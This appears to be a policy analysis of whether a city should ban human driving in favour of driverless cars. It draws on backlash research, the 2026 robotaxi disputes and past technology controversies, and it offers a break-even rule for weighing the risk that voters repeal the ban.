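A planner can use cameras and surveys to learn whether people obey a driving ban and how they feel about it, but not whether the city should have waited. Driverless cars would probably have spread without a ban, only more slowly, so the ban's benefit is the harm it prevents in the meantime. A ban that voters repeal might prevent very little harm, and it could leave fewer people using driverless cars than if the city had never passed it.

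### How backlash becomes delay

Opponents don't need a majority to delay a policy. The political scientist James Q. Wilson observed that when a policy burdens a few people and benefits many, the few have a much stronger reason to organise. If 5,000 professional drivers in the example city lost their work, they would know exactly what they had lost because of the ban, but the 45 people it saved each year would never know that it had saved them.

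Ordinary motorists can respond at the next election. In 2019 Milan began banning older, more polluting cars from most of the city. Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, found that owners of the banned cars typically lost about €3,750. In that year's European election, these owners were 13.5 percentage points more likely than owners of unaffected cars to vote for Lega, a right-wing party that opposed the ban. Owners who had received compensation were no more likely to switch to Lega. This is probably the closest available evidence on how a driving ban affects votes, and it gives cities a practical reason to compensate people for their losses.

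Opponents can also try to block a policy at any body that must agree to it. A driverless-taxi service may need a state law, a state permit and a city's cooperation, and blocking any one of these may be enough to stop it.

A law against trying again can do more damage than repeal, as the 38-year limit on seat-belt warnings did after the interlock. One city's rule can also lead states to restrict what other cities may do. In 2019 Berkeley, California, became the first American city to ban gas connections in new buildings. A federal appeals court struck the ban down in 2023, and by then about 20 states had passed laws to stop their cities from copying it. The first city to ban human driving could likewise prompt states to prohibit such bans, even where nobody had proposed one.

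### When backlash lasts

*Countermobilization* (Patashnik, 2023) argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach, or challenge arrangements people are strongly attached to. A ban on human driving could easily do all three. Patashnik's earlier book, *Reforms at Risk* (2008), helps explain why some reforms survive. After Congress deregulated air fares in 1978, airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, new companies entered the market, and Congress closed the agency that had controlled fares. Restoring the old system soon became very difficult. A reform is easier to reverse while people can still return to their old arrangements, so a driving ban would be most vulnerable in its first year or two, when most residents would still have their cars.

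The same reasoning suggests that backlash lasts when it creates arrangements of its own, such as a new law or a party commitment. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and charged better-off members extra to pay for it. Many of them were furious, and Congress repealed most of the expansion the next year. The expansion had included cover for prescription drugs, which Medicare members did not widely get until 2006. Cost was one reason for the delay, and politicians' reluctance to provoke another backlash was probably another.

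Ontario's wind farms are a similar case. Stokes (2016) estimated in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* that the province's governing party lost 4% to 10% of the vote within about three kilometres of a turbine. In 2018 a new government cancelled 758 renewable-energy contracts and repealed the law that had encouraged them, although high electricity bills had also made that law unpopular.

Intense opposition can also fail. London extended its charge on polluting vehicles to the outer suburbs in August 2023, just after the Conservatives had won a by-election by campaigning against the plan. Opponents destroyed hundreds of enforcement cameras, but the mayor, Sadiq Khan, kept the charge and won re-election the following May. Most drivers already had cars that met the standard, so fewer people had a lasting reason to oppose the charge, whereas a ban on human driving would affect nearly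 every driver.

### The robotaxi disputes of 2026

Officials in Minneapolis, Massachusetts, New York and San Diego argued in 2026 about whether to allow driverless taxis and on what terms. None of these places had banned human driving.

The Minneapolis City Council voted to require a paid human monitor in every driverless taxi, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the rule. Supporters wanted to protect thousands of rideshare jobs. They also wanted time to study the cars, since the rule would not have started until October 2027, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Frey's spokesperson called the rule "a back door ban" and warned that it could provoke the state into overriding the city. On 15 October seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed, MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of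 autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports. Supporters promised to try again, while neighbouring St Paul asked its planning commission to study the cars before suggesting any rules.

The veto did not bring driverless taxis to Minneapolis, where Waymo was still testing with people at the wheel. In the spring, Minnesota's legislature had failed to pass a bill allowing driverless cars. In CBS News' *Waymo's future in Twin Cities uncertain* (2026), Brad Tabke, a Democrat who co-chairs the House transport committee, said Republicans wanted the industry's wording and Democrats wanted more safety rules. The two sides' failure to agree therefore delayed the cars. One bill would have stopped cities from regulating the cars at all, and the City of Minneapolis (2026) opposed that part.

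Massachusetts had two rival bills on driverless cars in autumn 2025, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Union pushes back against bill blocking municipalities from banning autonomous cars*. Waymo supported one that would have licensed the cars and stopped cities from prohibiting them. Unions supported another that would have required a human operator on board, because they feared for the jobs of 70,000 app-based drivers and tens of thousands of truck and delivery drivers. They also argued that drivers do things a machine cannot. Uber driver Chiem Klot recalled rushing to hospital a passenger who had a metal object stuck in his neck.

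The following spring, Governor Maura Healey's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, suggested allowing driverless cars as part of a wider economic bill. Bennett (2026) reports in *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* that union leaders rejected the idea in meetings in April and May, partly because they expected driverless vehicles to spread to trucking and public transport. The administration left the proposal out of the bill, and neither chamber of the legislature added it. The public learned of this only at the end of November. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, gives much of the credit to the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 workers. The union's size probably mattered to the governor, but nobody knows whether the legislature would have approved the plan without the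 union's opposition.

Public opinion in Massachusetts seems to have been on the unions' side, though both sides had reasons to exaggerate. A coalition of unions paid for a poll of 500 voters in March, in which three-quarters opposed allowing driverless vehicles. Waymo's spokesman told MASSterList that opinion "completely flips" when people can use the cars. If he is right, keeping the cars out also keeps opposition high, though riders may have liked the cars more than other people did to begin with.

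In January, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis in the state outside New York City. She withdrew the plan a month later, and her spokesperson said "the support was not there", according to MotorBiscuit. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes Waymo's exclusion from the city itself to Mayor Zohran Mamdani, unions and the taxi lobby.

The New York opponents had different aims. Streetsblog Empire State reports that Uber supports the Independent Drivers Guild, which spoke of threats to safety and livelihoods. By September Uber was siding with a union to slow driverless cars, a move that Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, attributes to its rivalry with Waymo. Drivers' fears for their jobs may be justified whatever Uber's motives. Also in September, Waymo backed a new group of former officials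 and other prominent figures to win over the legislature, according to Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*.

San Diego's council called for more safeguards on driverless taxis in September, after reports that the taxis had got in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). In California, state agencies rather than cities license the taxis, so the council could ask for safeguards but not impose a ban.

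By May 2026, bills to widen the use of driverless vehicles had stalled in at least eight states. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) describes how labour groups used concerns about jobs, safety and local control to block them.

Fears about job losses and complaints about safety can therefore delay driverless cars even where people are still free to drive. If a planner bans human driving, some of the opposition that follows would have happened anyway. But a ban would give commuters and car enthusiasts a reason to join a coalition that two governors have already backed down from.

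### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Early backlash set nuclear power and genetically modified crops back by decades in some countries. People who warn against moving too fast often say this happened in general, which is too simple.

American nuclear power is a weaker example than it looks. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Electricity demand was growing more slowly, interest rates had risen and reactors had become more expensive to build. Protests and tighter safety rules explain part of the extra cost, but it is hard to say how much.

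In November 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected the opening of a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, and parliament banned nuclear power the next month. The reactor never ran, and the ban is still in force 48 years later. France also had large protests, but it built more than 50 reactors. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compares anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, and argues that their results depended heavily on the political institutions they faced. Austria's referendum let voters stop a reactor, which opponents in France had few ways to do.

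Genetically modified crops also fared very differently in Europe and the United States. The European Union approved no new ones between late 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize found mostly in Spain. In the United States, modified varieties now cover more than 90% of the land planted with maize, soya and cotton. The first modified soya reached Europe in 1996 mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. That same year, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of saying that beef was safe. Losing the choice at a time when they distrusted regulators probably made Europeans more hostile to modified crops, though farming interests and trade disputes also mattered.

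A delay is harmful only if the new technology would have been better than what people used instead. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that closing reactors led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air. It is less clear what Europeans lost by growing fewer genetically modified crops, since their farmers had other ways to control pests.

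One prediction of this kind, about driverless cars, already looks wrong. In 2018, soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, Jack Barkenbus argued in Issues in Science and Technology's *Self-Driving Cars* that early crashes would make a sceptical public feel betrayed. He thought this could set the cars back "for decades". Eight years later, Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities, according to Popa. Backlash has helped keep the company out of New York and Boston, but not out of Phoenix or San Francisco.

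In all three cases, the longest delays happened only in places where opponents could stop the technology by law and people had a tolerable alternative. Both conditions would hold in a city that banned human driving, because voters could repeal the ban and go back to driving. Driverless cars could therefore be set back by decades in that city, even if they do well elsewhere.

### A break-even rule

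A planner can compare restricting now with waiting. Let G be the number of deaths a ban prevents if it holds, and L the number of extra deaths, compared with waiting, if the city repeals it. If r is the chance of repeal, a ban prevents (1 − r) × G deaths on average and causes r × L. Restricting now is better when the first number is larger, which means when:

r < G / (G + L)

In the example city, moving all driving to AI would prevent 45 deaths a year. Suppose AI does 30% of the driving now and would reach 90% in three years without a ban, or immediately with one. The ban would move an extra 60% of driving to AI for three years, so G is 0.6 × 45 × 3, or 81 deaths. Suppose also that for eight years after a repeal, AI's share would be 20 percentage points lower than if the city had waited. L is 0.2 × 45 × 8, or 72 deaths, and the break-even chance of repeal is 81/153, or about 53%.

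The answer depends heavily on how much damage a repeal does:

| Fall in AI's share after repeal | How long it lasts | L | Restrict now if the chance of repeal is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2 years | 18 | 82% |
| 10 points | 8 years | 36 | 69% |
| 20 points | 8 years | 72 | 53% |
| 40 points | 8 years | 144 | 36% |
| 20 points | 20 years | 180 | 31% |

The 40-point row slightly overstates the damage because AI's share can't fall by 40 points while it is only 30%. Correcting for this raises the break-even from 36% to 38%.

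The rule also leaves out any deaths that a ban prevents before it is repealed. A ban that lasted a year before repeal would prevent 27 deaths, which would lower L from 72 to 45 and raise the break-even to 64%. But a repeal might discourage other cities. If nine similar cities each ended up with an AI share two points lower for eight years, that would add about 65 deaths to L and reduce the break-even to 37%.

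Waiting may be riskier than the rule assumes. The disputes of 2026 show that adoption of driverless cars can stall without a ban. If that happened, AI's share would not reach 90% in three years and G would be larger. The city might also want a ban later, and voters could repeal that one too.

The largest assumption is that the cars are as safe as the planner thinks. If their death rate were 1.5 per 100 million miles instead of 0.3, the ban would cause 27 extra deaths over the three years, and repealing it would save lives. The planner should therefore use the rule only after the safety evidence has passed the earlier checks.

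The rule counts only deaths. Counting injuries would raise both G and L, and if both rose in proportion, the break-even would not change. Lost jobs, the cost of replacing cars and the loss of freedom all count against the ban, and people bear some of these losses even if the city later repeals it. A planner who thinks the chance of repeal is 50% should therefore not go ahead just because that is below the 53% break-even.

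The chance of repeal is hard to estimate. Many American states repealed or weakened their motorcycle helmet laws, but few repealed their seat belt laws. A ban on human driving has something in common with both, so reasonable estimates could range from 20% to 60%. That range includes the break-even of 53%, so the planner could not use it to decide on the ban. The planner could look for ways to make repeal less likely or less damaging, such as compensating drivers or starting with a few streets. A smaller ban leaves the break-even unchanged if G and L shrink in proportion, but it puts fewer lives at stake.

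### When backlash is useful

Opponents sometimes notice faults that planners and companies have missed or played down, so backlash can have benefits that the calculation so far has left out. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department recorded more than 50 incidents in which driverless cars had interfered with its work. State regulators still voted in August to let Waymo and Cruise expand. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the state's request. A California law in force since July 2026 lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. The firefighters' complaints probably made the cars safer, and regulators could have acted on them sooner.

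Opponents of genetically modified food also found a real fault in the system for keeping unapproved crops out of human food. In 2000 campaigners tested taco shells from American shops and found a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animals. Companies recalled about 300 products. Health officials later found no evidence that the maize had caused allergic reactions.

Backlash can also delay a system that isn't ready. Rogelberg notes that Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco in December 2025 because a power cut had disabled the traffic lights, and that the company temporarily suspended its service. A ban on human driving might have left residents with no way to drive around the blockage or leave, so opponents who delayed such a ban would have helped the city.

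However, delay is rarely useful by itself. In the example city, a year's delay would result in 27 more deaths if AI's death rate were 0.3, and nine fewer if it were 1.5. A planner who could learn nothing from the delay should welcome it only if the higher rate was more than 75% likely. Delay is much more valuable if somebody uses the time to test the cars in power cuts, or to check whether fire engines can get past them. Barkenbus suggested using the time to put driver-assistance features in every new car. If those features made human drivers much safer, a ban would save fewer lives, and its benefits might no longer outweigh its drawbacks.

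### Telling a warning from mere resistance

A warning is a claim about the world that somebody can check. "Driverless cars blocked our engine on three calls last month" is a warning, because the fire department and the company will both have records. "People will never accept this" is a prediction about resistance, and "I don't want to give up my car" is a preference. The preference should count in deciding whether a ban is fair, but it is not evidence that driverless cars are dangerous.

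The planner should check the claim before considering who made it. In July 2026 a team at Hunter College in New York, led by the former traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles. Waymo pointed out serious errors, and the team retracted the report. The revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer crashes with injuries and 87% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). Schwartz is a leading sceptic of the cars and Waymo sells rides in them, so a planner would have had to look at the data rather than their interests to see which of them was right. Schwartz still thought there were problems.

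It also helps to ask opponents what would change their minds. Someone worried about fire engines might be satisfied by a year in which none was blocked on a call, while someone who would oppose the ban whatever the evidence has a different objection. Supporters should answer the same question, because a planner who can't name any result that would count against the ban may be ignoring warnings.

Some objections deserve a response even though they aren't warnings about safety. Massachusetts drivers who feared for their jobs were probably right that some of them would lose work to driverless taxis, which is a reason to compensate them. Klot's story about the injured passenger is also worth checking, because a driverless taxi might not do what the human driver did. A city could ask operators what their cars do when a passenger is bleeding, and require a quick route to hospital or a call to an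 ambulance.

### Proceeding, amending, pausing or withdrawing

A planner who has sorted the objections still has to decide what to do about the ban:

| What the planner finds | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The safety claims against the ban fail when checked, its benefits still justify its costs, and repeal is clearly less likely than the break-even | Proceed, and publish the checks | Opponents cite a crash study that its authors have retracted |
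| The ban has a fault or an unfair cost that the city can fix without losing most of the benefit | Amend | Taxi drivers lose work without compensation |
| The cars may have a serious fault, and nobody can yet say how common it is | Pause, and let people drive in the meantime | Cars block fire engines during a power cut |
| The cars are not safer for third parties, a milder rule would do nearly as well, or repeal is likely and no amendment would help | Withdraw | Local crash data show no improvement |

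Pausing is the hardest choice to get right. A pause with no end date can become a repeal without a vote, and opponents of the restriction have a reason to prolong it. But if the city ends a pause before anyone has found the fault, people may get hurt, and residents would have good reason to distrust the next announcement. The city should say what it is checking, who will judge the result and when they will report. As in a trial, residents also need a practical way to travel without the driverless cars.

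The city should choose the main triggers before the ban starts. For example, it could agree to pause the ban if driverless cars blocked emergency crews more than a set number of times in a month, and to withdraw it if a year of local data showed no fall in injuries to third parties. An independent body should check whether the triggers have been met, because officials who have worked on the ban for years will be tempted to treat every complaint as resistance.

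A ban can be worth withdrawing even when the driverless cars are safe. Suppose the planner puts the chance of repeal at 70% and the break-even point at 53%, and no amendment seems likely to help. Ending the ban voluntarily might then do less damage than fighting until voters elect a council that outlaws any future attempt. The city could keep the driverless service as an option, continue publishing its crash record, and propose a ban again if more residents came to support it.
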